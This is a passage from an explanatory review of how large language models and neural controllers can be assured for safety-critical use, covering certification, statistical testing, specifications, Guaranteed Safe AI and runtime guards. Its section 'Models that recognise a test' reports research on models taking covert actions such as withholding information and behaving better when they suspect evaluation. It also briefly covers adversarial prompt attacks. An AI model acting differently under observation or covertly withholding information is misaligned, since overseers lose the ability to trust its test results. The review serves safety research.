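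The formula would be the same for a network with a trillion parameters. But testers have to estimate p from samples, and larger distances require many more samples. If every copy gets the same answer, 1,000 copies support a distance of 2.46σ with 99.9 per cent confidence, and 100,000 copies support 3.81σ. A hundred times the computation therefore increases the distance by only about half. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. At 10¹⁴ operations a run, a language model would need 10¹⁹ operations to do the same for a single input.

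The network also has to classify images correctly with the noise added. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method certified a correct answer for 49 per cent of images at a distance of 0.5. This distance allows one colour value to change by half its range if the others stay the same. If all 150,000 values change equally, each can change by only a third of a step on the usual 255-step scale.

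Smoothing transfers poorly to text because there is no way to add a small amount of noise to a word. Some researchers add noise to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but most of the resulting lists don't correspond to any word. Others delete or replace tokens. Kumar and colleagues proposed a related method in 2023 called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker hides a harmful request by adding up to 20 tokens at the end. A filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter flags that request as harmful.

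If the attacker can insert the 20 tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens, there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ ways to remove 20 of them, whatever the filter's size. Such certificates also measure change by the number of tokens changed, which is a poor measure of changed meaning because adding "not" can reverse a request and a harmless paraphrase may replace every word.

### What samples have certified

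Most statistical guarantees for language models are simpler. Testers describe a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, count the good responses and compute a confidence interval. Lumos is a programming language for describing such distributions. Chaudhary and colleagues used it with Scenic and a driving simulator to question two vision-language models with 7 billion parameters each. They showed each model 200 scenes for every combination of question and weather. These are the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the share of correct answers:

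| Question | Llava, clear | Llava, heavy rain | Qwen2-VL, clear | Qwen2-VL, heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | 89–96% | 50–62% | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Does the car need to stop? | 19–30% | 58–71% | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Does a building block the route? | 58–73% | 48–63% | 76–88% | 81–91% |

The method needed only the models' answers, and calling the model took 99 per cent of the computing time when Chaudhary and colleagues profiled their system. The correct answer to the question about turning right in the rain was always yes, so Qwen2-VL's mistake was to reject a turn it could have made, although they present this as a critical safety failure. Llava's mistakes about stopping are more worrying. In one scene with a barrier ahead, it answered that the road was clear.

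Even 200 correct answers out of 200 would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.8 per cent. A sample of this size is enough to show that neither model should drive a car, but showing that a better model could would take a far larger one.

Other researchers let the model decline to answer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, sets a threshold on a confidence score so that errors among the answered questions stay below a target. There is a limit to how well this can work. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 answers wrong and the target is 10 per cent. If the score picks out only wrong answers, the model has to decline at least 15.6 of the 100, which leaves 8.4 errors in 84.4 answers. In general, with an ordinary error rate μ and a target α, the model must decline at least

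(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all questions. The 24 per cent is the error of a model with 72 billion parameters at finding names in text. A model with 3 billion had an error of 42 per cent, so it would have to decline at least 35.6 per cent. Here the larger model is easier to certify because it makes fewer mistakes.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and the best of three statistical methods certified only 80 of them at the strict targets. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) had similar difficulty certifying models that state their own confidence. It certified three pairs of model and task at an error limit of 20 per cent and none at 10 per cent, although the best pair was wrong 8.1 per cent of the time in the final test.

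Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, did better, answering 77 per cent of questions at an error rate of 2 per cent across eight datasets. They acknowledge that this limits the frequency of errors but not their severity. All of these limits are many orders of magnitude above the failure rates engineers want for aircraft or braking systems. More samples would narrow the intervals but would not lower the error rate of a model that is wrong 2 per cent of the time.

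### Every response to one prompt

Random sampling wastes effort when a model keeps giving the same likely response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. The method is therefore not strictly black-box, although it ignores the parameters. Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a car should stop, and the right answer is yes. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.06, which leaves 0.04 for all other responses. The engineer then knows, without examining those other responses, that the model answers correctly with a probability between 0.90 and 0.94. Unlike a confidence interval, these limits can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

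The program always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order settles all responses above a given probability in fewer runs of the model. On models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method.

The limits are tightest when a few responses account for most of the probability. If a response has 100 tokens and the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely response has a probability of about one in 38,000. The program would have to examine a huge number of responses before its limits became useful.

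Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for rare harmful responses. For one harmful request to a model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and gave a range of zero to 5.2 per cent for the probability of one. Their search established that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. A lower limit like this can help expose an unsafe model, but Wadhwa and colleagues point out that it can never show that a model is safe.

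### Too many texts to check

Nazeri and colleagues note that the number of possible responses depends on the vocabulary and the length of the text, not on the parameters. The same is true of prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

ways to fill 20 positions. A model with 13,000 parameters and the same vocabulary would have just as many. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state the consequence: in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier must try every input, because the one it leaves out could be the exception.

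ACAS Xu also has too many inputs to try one by one, since five 32-bit numbers allow about 10⁴⁸ combinations. A proof doesn't have to try each one because it uses the network's parameters to cover a whole region of inputs at once. A black-box method can't do this, so researchers who want certainty about generated text have to reduce the number of texts or replace the model with something simpler.

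Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, reduce the number of texts to check. At each step, their program keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a fixed limit. It puts all other tokens into a single "rest" state. The result is a Markov chain, a diagram in which each state is a piece of text and each arrow has a probability. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, can then compute the probability of reaching a given kind of text.

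In one experiment, they started with "The player won because" and looked for words associated with men in the next five tokens. They kept at most 15 tokens per step, up to a combined probability of 80 per cent:

| Model | Parameters | States | Time to build and check | Probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 2 billion | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.20% |
| Genstruct-7B | 7 billion | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 2.24% |
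| Llama-2-7b | 7 billion | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 255,085 | 13 hours | 3.65% |

The three larger models have about the same number of parameters, but one produced nine times as many states as another. The number of states depends on how widely a model spreads its probability across tokens.

The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the reduced process. If each step keeps 80 per cent of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or about a third. The 3.65 per cent is therefore a lower limit, and the program did not check most of what Mistral-7B might write. The longest texts they checked had ten generated tokens, with at most three choices for each.

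Agarwal and colleagues try to replace the model with a weighted automaton, which is a fixed set of states with a weight on every transition. It scores a text by multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results for all paths. Established algorithms can compare and check such automata, so a faithful translation of a language model would be valuable.

Agarwal and colleagues' translation covers a transformer with one layer. They first rewrite attention as a running calculation of two totals, the weighted sum of the values and the sum of the weights. This calculation needs the last token's query from the start, so it can't simply read a text from left to right. They then tabulate the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length, and look for a small automaton that reproduces the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings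 and endings of at most two tokens each, the table already has about 10²⁰ entries. They acknowledge that the growth of this table has kept them from trying the method on a real transformer.

### When use differs from the tests

Sampling avoids these enormous numbers, but its results apply only if future use resembles the tests. Engineers can estimate a car's operational profile by recording where and when people drive. They know much less about how people will use a general-purpose model, and the profile can change completely when a new customer adopts it.

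Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 programming requests and one in 100 medical questions. In a test with 1 per cent medical questions and 99 per cent programming requests, it fails about once in 5,000 prompts. If a hospital then uses it only for medical questions, it will fail about 50 times as often as in the test, even though the test's failure rate was calculated correctly.

A guarantee established on one dataset can fail badly on another. When Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another, the errors exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. These were hard cases, because the model's ordinary error rate on the new data was already above the target. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a threshold chosen on ARC, a set of science questions, was meant to keep errors below 20 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions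 that many people answer wrongly, one model exceeded that limit by 30.6 percentage points, so about half of its answers were wrong.

Some users also search for failures deliberately. If one prompt in a billion makes a model do something dangerous, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it every day and publish it for others, so the one-in-a-billion rate may not predict how often the failure occurs in use. People can attack a car's camera too, but weather and traffic don't adapt to exploit its weaknesses.

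Testers can include known attacks in the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95 per cent confidence that one model with 4 billion parameters had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under such prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues found that, for every model and task they tried, at least 42 per cent of the adversarial contexts in their distribution were risky. These figures are good evidence about the attacks the testers thought of, but may be weak evidence about attacks people invent after the developer has blocked the known ones.

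Like a repair, any update to a model's parameters, settings or instructions resets the count of tests to zero unless someone can show that the change was harmless. A carmaker that runs its own copy of Mistral Large 4 can freeze all three, but one that uses a model over the internet may depend on the provider to do so. Size matters because a large model's tests are expensive, and the developer has to pay for them again after each reset.

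### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. Apollo Research, which examines AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information from its user. In tests unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

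In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use by giving them transcripts of both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given a random pair of one test and one real transcript, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13 per cent of automated audits. That is a different measure, and it misses any recognition that the model did not put into words. Models released since then are considerably more capable.

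Test recognition could greatly weaken the limit that the 3/n rule gives. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, recognises 90 per cent of tests, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only 300 of 3,000 tests then provide any information about real use, so passing all 3,000 supports a failure rate limit of one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. Even that limit assumes the 300 unrecognised tests are typical of real use.

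A model can recognise a test only if its input contains clues that are absent in real use. Testers can remove most of these clues by replaying real conversations or recorded drives. This works less well for the rare and dangerous situations that matter most, because few recordings of them exist and testers have to invent the rest.

### No credit for the design

Conservative Bayesian inference can't strengthen these results as it does for aircraft software, because it requires prior confidence in the design, which nobody has for a language model. Experience with earlier models helps only a little, because a new training run can introduce failures they didn't have.

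A more basic obstacle is that the calculation starts from the probability that the system contains no faults at all. For a language model that picks its tokens at random from the full distribution, that probability is zero rather than 95 per cent, because every token, and therefore every harmful text, has some chance of being produced. Nazeri and colleagues likewise note that after safety training, a model's probability of harm may be extremely small but is rarely exactly zero.

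An engineer can remove most of these responses by allowing only the few most likely tokens at each step, but still needs a reason to believe that the remaining responses are harmless. The calculation could instead start from confidence that the failure rate is below some tiny value, such as one in a trillion, but that confidence would also need a justification. Without either justification, the engineer gets no tenfold gain from the design and needs the full three billion tests to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

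## Can correct behaviour and conditions of use be written down for a language model?

Some people regard open-ended use, rather than size, as the decisive obstacle to assuring a language model. If computers became so fast that a trillion parameters no longer mattered, an engineer could attempt any proof about Mistral Large 4 or run three billion tests in a second. The engineer would still have to decide what to prove and which responses count as failures.

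Every method needs a statement of what counts as a failure and where the system will be used. A proof needs a property and a set of inputs. Testing needs a way to tell a pass from a fail and an operational profile to draw tests from. A guard needs a rule for when to intervene, and a safety case needs a top claim about a defined environment. Without these, even a very small model can't be assured.

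### Advisories, pixels and conversations

For ACAS Xu, the rule about an intruder approaching from the left consists of five input ranges and four comparisons, each between the score for "strong right" and one of the other scores. Anyone can check a single output against the rule in seconds.

The pedestrian detector has no such rule, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. People can label photographs, but only one at a time. The specification problem is therefore older than language models and affects much smaller networks. Engineers can partly avoid it because the detector is part of a car. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that safety can sometimes be formalised for a whole vehicle even when correct object detection can't. A collision is easy to define regardless of what the camera recorded, and perception contracts link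 that definition to errors that engineers can measure.

Failure is harder to define for a general assistant than for a machine that can crash. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. "Eat nothing for 24 hours" is harmless to most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes insulin. Because the harm depends on the reader, a formal rule would need a detailed model of the world. A weaker rule would forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking it would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. Even with all the facts, people would disagree about borderline cases of harm.

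Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar example. A user who asks a language model to rewrite a text may be a non-native speaker seeking help or a plagiarist. The request and the correct output could be identical in both cases, so no list of forbidden outputs can distinguish them.

Developers can instead measure something simpler, such as how often reviewers rate responses as harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may match people's judgement of harm in normal use but stop matching it once a system is optimised to score well on the measure. For example, a model trained to satisfy reviewers could learn to give bad advice that sounds careful.

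### Small changes to a sentence

Researchers who verify image networks prove local robustness, so they need only a correct label for one photograph rather than a definition of a pedestrian. This is a reasonable substitute because changing each pixel slightly doesn't turn a pedestrian into an empty road.

Researchers have applied the same idea to text. A language network first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a verifier can try to prove that the network's answer stays the same when those numbers change slightly. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, explain why this works badly, using the film review "the movie was good":

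- Nearly all the points around an embedding correspond to no word. A wrong answer at one of those points can make the proof fail, although no user could ever type it.
- Embeddings reflect the company that words keep, so "good" and "bad" often lie close together. If the region around "good" includes "bad", a successful proof shows that the network makes a mistake.
- The method covers only replacements of single words. A proof for "the movie was good" may cover "the film was nice" but not "an enjoyable thriller".

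Checking only the real words in the region solves the first problem but not the other two.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested whether training for this kind of robustness helps with real language. They trained small networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tried them on sentences containing a negation ("This thriller movie is not bad") or mixed sentiment ("A very poor plot for a very good movie"). Some of the networks had been trained with interval bounds to withstand small changes to the embeddings. Each figure is the average accuracy of 20 networks:

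| Network and type of sentence | Ordinary training | Trained for changes of 0.001 | Trained for changes of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, negation | 40% | 39% | 42% |
| Fully connected, mixed sentiment | 47% | 29% | 28% |
| Convolutional, negation | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| Convolutional, mixed sentiment | 48% | 54% | 45% |

Robustness training raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negated sentences only to about the level of guessing. BERT, a larger language model, got 79 per cent of them right without any robustness training. Current language models are far more capable than BERT, so the low scores are mainly of historical interest, but the problems with the definition don't depend on how good the model is.

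La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose a definition of robustness based on meaning. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new sentences whose correct labels are known. The model is robust to that rule if its accuracy on the new sentences is no more than a chosen margin below its usual accuracy. With a usual accuracy of 90 per cent and a margin of 5 points, BERT would need at least 85 per cent on negated sentences, which it would not reach.

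This definition suits language much better, but it assumes an ideal judge who knows the right answer for every film review and rejects any other text, such as a risotto recipe. A person can do this for film reviews. But a general assistant is supposed to handle recipes too, and a judge who knew the right response to every request would already have the missing specification.

### Hazards without a fixed function

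Hazard analysis starts from what a system is for. The designers of the SMIRK braking system could list two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking unnecessarily, because the camera network had only one function. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can do the same for other AI systems with specific functions, although new kinds of harm may require new methods. For a general-purpose model, engineers would have to consider every function anyone might give it and every environment where it might be used.

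A system with an operational design domain must also detect when it leaves that domain. A self-driving car approved only for motorways, for example, has to hand over control when it leaves one. An assistant that accepts any request has no such boundary, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse or a parent.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that a general-purpose model should perhaps meet a stricter standard than any single application, because it will receive more requests in total. If each of 1,000 applications makes a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million requests means one failure a day for each application but 1,000 a day for the model.

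The first of their three main proposals for such models is a generic contract, a set of general principles that the model should follow in every application. They mention the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as one example, but they would want an external guard to enforce it. They concede that such a guard can't provide assurance, because it would need an accurate picture of the situation to apply the principles.

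Their second proposal is for developers to provide interfaces that let application builders attach their own checks. This seems the most useful of the three, because those builders know what the application is for and can analyse its hazards.

The third is resilience, which means preparing to detect failures, limit the damage and recover. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend it where some failures are tolerable but not where the harm would be irreversible. Learning from failures may also be slow. They cite an example from Philip Koopman, the specialist in self-driving safety, in which two systems each fail about once in a million requests:

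| | Number of faults | How often each fault causes a failure | Faults seen after a billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 100 | Once in 100 million requests | Practically all |
| Second system | 100,000 | Once in 100 billion requests | About 1% |

If engineers repaired every fault they had seen, the first system would become almost free of failures, while the second would still fail nearly as often as before. Bloomfield and Rushby expect serious failures of language models to resemble those of the second system. They give no measurements to support this, but a model with many different uses has more opportunities for rare faults.

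### Giving the model a smaller job

A general-purpose language model can be limited to a narrow task. For example, one that only chose among the five ACAS Xu advisories would have the same specification as the networks it replaced. Supporters of such limits accept that open-ended use makes a specification impossible, and conclude that safety-critical machines should not allow it.

Narrowing the job also removes hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical adviser built on a language model does not need instructions for making chemical weapons, so its designers can block requests for them. They suggest finding many of the remaining hazards by asking what harm an incompetent or malicious person could do in the same role. In their view, this would have warned Microsoft about Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Users took less than a day to teach it to make racist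 remarks, and Microsoft shut it down.

However, a narrow job doesn't always have a precise specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give, as one example, a medical agent that should "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment. That describes a good doctor, but a computer can't check it. Their example for a self-driving car is much closer to a specification. It is a rulebook in which each rule assigns a value to the car's behaviour and some rules take priority over others, with a smaller set of core rules for conditions outside the normal domain.

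Narrowing a model's task works best when someone can check the result independently. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a trusted tool can confirm that a plan or a piece of code meets its requirements, it doesn't matter how the model produced it. Engineers also need something other than a prompt to confine the model to its task, because a prompt that tells it to discuss only braking doesn't remove its other abilities.

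### Rules written by a language model

Even when rules are already written down, translating them into a formal language takes a lot of skilled work. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to express the rules in the Texas traffic handbook in a simple scenario language. Each scenario describes the surroundings, the road, the vehicles and people, and an "oracle", which is the condition the car must meet to pass. They checked the output at several levels for fabricated content, then translated the scenarios into tests for the CARLA driving simulator.

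The tests exposed faults in three driving systems. MMFN didn't stop at a stop sign, Autoware hit the vehicle in front, and LAV didn't react to a pedestrian crossing the road. The developers used the recorded data to find the causes. The study doesn't report how many rules GPT-4 translated wrongly, so it gives weaker evidence that the method's specifications are complete than that the method finds faults.

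Accident records are another possible source. In the same study, the researchers showed a photograph of a collision to LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text. It described the overturned car correctly, but when asked what might have led to the crash, it suggested speeding, distraction and poor visibility, which could apply to almost any crash. By March 2026, according to Zheng and colleagues, researchers were using language models to extract specifications from accident reports and regulations and turn them into tests for cars and drones.

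Checking a translation is harder than checking its grammar. Suppose the handbook requires a car to stop at a stop sign before it enters the junction, and the model writes

F (speed = 0),

where F means "at some point". Zheng and colleagues would check a generated specification for correct syntax, consistent types, whether anything can satisfy it, whether it traces back to a requirement, and whether it fits observed behaviour. This formula could pass the first four checks. Only the last might reveal the mistake, for instance if the engineers have a recording of a car that ignores the sign and parks a minute later. The formula accepts that car, but a driver would not.

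Bloomfield and Rushby describe a common way to automate part of the checking, in which a verification tool returns its error reports to the model until the formal version passes. That helps with rules that contradict each other, but the stop-sign formula contains no contradiction. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems look for cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. Comparing "stops at some point" with "stops before the junction" would turn up a car that drives through the junction without stopping and parks later, and a person would only have to judge that one case. The comparison would not reveal a requirement that both versions left out.

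Language models can therefore make specifications easier to write where people already agree on the rules, but a general assistant has no equivalent of the Texas handbook. At the March 2026 meeting, Ruzica Piskac of Yale University said that legal, policy and ethical considerations often make it hard to formalise properties in advance. After an incident, investigators can use her framework, SOID, to change what the system observed and calculate whether it would have acted differently. This helps them assign responsibility but doesn't guarantee safety beforehand.

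### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious answer to the specification problem comes from the 17 authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests can't justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and they propose three components that could:

1. A world model describes mathematically what may happen as a result of the AI system's outputs.
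2. A safety specification states which results are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the world model and switch to a safer backup if they differ. The approach extends the closed-loop proofs for cars and aircraft to much more complicated surroundings. In the car and aircraft proofs, the plant's equations are the world model.

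In the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. A proof would therefore apply only to a simplified model of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software came with a guarantee against certain programming errors but no proof that the craft would land safely.

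*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it includes everything that could really happen. For example, it can include every temperature below 50 degrees without predicting which one will occur. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety for all of them.

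This reply is convincing for some physical systems, but it can make the result too cautious. The car in the earlier braking example takes four seconds to stop from 20 metres a second. If the model allows pedestrians to run in any direction at 3 metres a second, a pedestrian could cover 12 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow for anyone within about 12 metres of its path. For a chatbot, a model that allows readers to do anything with advice would rule out nearly all of it. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it.

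Dickson also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can itself include probabilities and that the aim is a limit on the risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does define the approach in this way, so the accusation is unfair to that paper. But the limit still depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the case where the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A proof that covers n steps then supports a confidence of at least

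(1 − ε)ⁿ

in the real world. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, an hour contains 72,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only 93 per cent confidence for that hour. To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error in the model doesn't always cause harm, so the true risk may be much lower, but someone would have to show that.

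Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the biology and chemistry some proposals need are far beyond the state of the art. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not by itself reveal whether a molecule is toxic to humans. They reply that any AI system powerful enough to be a serious danger would need reliable plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't follow, because the system might rely on a model that no human can inspect, and the proposal needs one that people can trust. Their more persuasive reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are at least written down.

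Critics also doubt that proofs can cover more than a short period. The co-author replies that a short period may be enough if the proof shows that a backup controller can still recover. The 42-metre braking rule already works this way, but it is less clear what recovery would mean after a chatbot has given someone dangerous advice.

Young raises a more theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One supporting result is that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. As with neural networks, that would rule out a method that is fast in every case but leave room for systems designed to be easy to verify. One supporter of formal verification made this point in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*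 and predicted that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at proving theorems by 2026.

Work on proofs has moved in the direction supporters hoped. At the March 2026 meeting, Vijay Ganesh of the Georgia Institute of Technology described dramatic breakthroughs in mathematics from combining language models with theorem provers. Specifications and world models remain harder. Bloomfield and Rushby called proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative in 2025, and after the 2026 meeting Zheng and colleagues still listed writing specifications and keeping abstract models faithful to reality among the open research challenges. Their plan for cars and drones also relies on explicit world models and specifications.

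The most convincing examples of the approach have an unusually clear specification. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a program that extracts the algorithm from a small network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the extracted code adds any numbers correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to translate software from one programming language to another, with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one. Addition already has an exact definition, and the old program provides most of the specification for its translation.

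## Can monitors and guards contain a large model?

A guard works without any information about the inside of the model, so the size problem seems not to affect it at all. The braking guard takes over when the car is 42 metres from an obstacle, whether the command to keep driving comes from a network with 13,000 parameters or one with a trillion, and the proof that the car then stops in time is the same. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models that help to control machines and networks, Du and Chan (2026) likewise note that a filter on commands limits the effect of an error whatever its source.

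Du and Chan find that such guarantees weaken as the model gains more direct control over the machine's movements. They are strongest when the model finishes its work before the machine runs, for example by writing controller code that engineers then verify. While the machine is running, a large model can adjust the settings of a verified controller, propose plans that a logic checker accepts or rejects, or issue movement commands itself.

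### Adjusting a verified controller

Suppose a cruise controller sets a car's acceleration to half the difference between a target speed and the current speed, so a car that is 4 m/s too slow accelerates at 2 m/s². A language model chooses the target based on the weather report and the passengers' requests. The model may take several seconds to answer, or fail to answer at all, so the controller keeps the old target until it receives a new one.

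Du and Chan write the model's choice as

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the model's error. If the target is 2 m/s too high, the car accelerates by 1 m/s² more than it should and finally settles 2 m/s above the ideal speed. In general, the command is wrong by at most L × |δ|, where L (here 0.5) measures how strongly the controller reacts to its settings. A machine is input-to-state stable if a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance from where it should be. In such a machine, a limited error by the language model has a limited effect.

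Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because nobody can yet say how large δ may be. A language model can sound confident when it is wrong, and they consider bounding its error the most important open problem in the field.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by limiting the settings. If the controller accepts only targets from 0 to 15 m/s, δ can't exceed 15, and engineers can verify the controller for every target in that range. The proof holds for a model of any size. But a car that holds a steady 15 m/s in thick fog is stable but unsafe, so it still needs the braking guard.

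A machine that is stable in each of two modes may still become unstable if it switches between them too often or at the wrong moments. Engineers can require a minimum time between switches, but Du and Chan report that hardly anyone has analysed what happens when a language model triggers them.

### Plans that a checker can reject

Xu, Liu and Kong (2026), in *SafePilot*, state the claim that large models defeat the older methods very directly. They consider existing methods for assuring neural networks inadequate for language models because of the enormous number of parameters and the wide range of uses. Their own system avoids the parameters by checking only the plan that the model writes:

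1. The user describes a task and its rules in a fixed format that still allows ordinary language.
2. A language model translates the rules into logical formulas. A human expert approves them or asks for new ones.
3. The model writes a complete plan.
4. Two conventional programs check the plan against the formulas. Z3 handles rules about objects and their properties, and Spot handles rules about the order of events.
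5. If the plan breaks a rule, the model learns which step was wrong and why, and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

For difficult tasks, SafePilot first splits the goal into parts. It judges difficulty by the average probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If a later part fails repeatedly, SafePilot changes the plan for an earlier part.

In one example, a driver has to reach cities F and G but must visit C and D before G. The model's first route was A, B, C, B, F, G, which misses D. After the checker returned the rule that the route broke, the model produced a valid 11-step route.

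Xu and colleagues tested the system on 50 such navigation problems, with 7 to 15 cities, and on 50 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of 5 to 13 blocks. They used GPT-4o for both, along with the older GPT-3.5-turbo for Blocksworld, and allowed 20 attempts. In Blocksworld, a single attempt seldom gave a valid plan, and almost never did when there were many blocks. More attempts helped, and explaining the error helped further. The full system, which also splits goals, solved the most problems, but its success rate fell noticeably as the number of blocks grew.

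Repeated attempts help less on hard problems. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds. If each has a 1 per cent chance, that figure falls to 18 per cent.

As long as its checking programs work correctly, SafePilot outputs only plans that satisfy the approved formulas, so its violation rate against them is zero by design. Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that it will output a plan. The checker turns a planner that makes dangerous mistakes into one that sometimes gives no answer, which is a real gain if the machine can wait.

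The low success with many blocks is weak evidence that the task is hard. Anyone can solve Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks, which takes at most 52 actions for 13 blocks. Du and Chan describe an alternative, LLM+P, in which the language model only translates the problem and a conventional planner solves it. That seems the better design wherever such a planner exists.

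The guarantee also depends on the formulas being correct. A mistranslated rule, like the stop-sign formula that accepts a car parking a minute later, could let a bad plan through, so the expert's review is part of the safety argument.

Finally, the checker assumes that every action has its stated effect. SafePilot has carried out a verified plan for one of the block problems on a real six-joint robot arm. But if an arm drops a block at step 5, the proof no longer covers step 6. Some other systems check each step just before the machine takes it. This allows for surprises, but a series of permitted steps can make the goal unreachable. Engineers could combine the two methods by checking the whole plan first and checking again whenever the real state differs from the predicted one.

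*SafeOrchestrate* (2026) applies a similar check to language models that operate household or industrial devices. It was more reliable than a language model alone, especially on tasks with several devices or a required order. Most of its test tasks had no safety constraints, though, and the paper shows such constraints being enforced only in a worked example.

### Filtering a robot's movements

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into robot movements. Du and Chan place RT-2, an early model of this kind, among the systems with essentially no formal guarantee of their own. Any guarantee would have to come from a filter between the model and the motors. *VLSA* (2025) proposes such a filter as a "plug-and-play" layer for existing models.

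The usual choice is a barrier filter like the one for the braking car. It might slow the robot's hand as the hand nears a glass, using their positions but none of the model's parameters.

A real arm also has an elbow that can hit things, and people near it move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) deals with this harder case. A filter for this case has to calculate a margin for every part of the arm, and it needs an upper bound on how fast people can move.

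Some harms are hard to express as a distance. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes an experiment in which a robot must handle a bag without spilling it. Without a filter, the robot always lifted the bag and spilled it. With a simple filter that switches between the original command and a safe one, the robot lifted the bag the least but hardly moved it along the table. The paper's own filter learns the margin from data and is meant to correct commands more smoothly.

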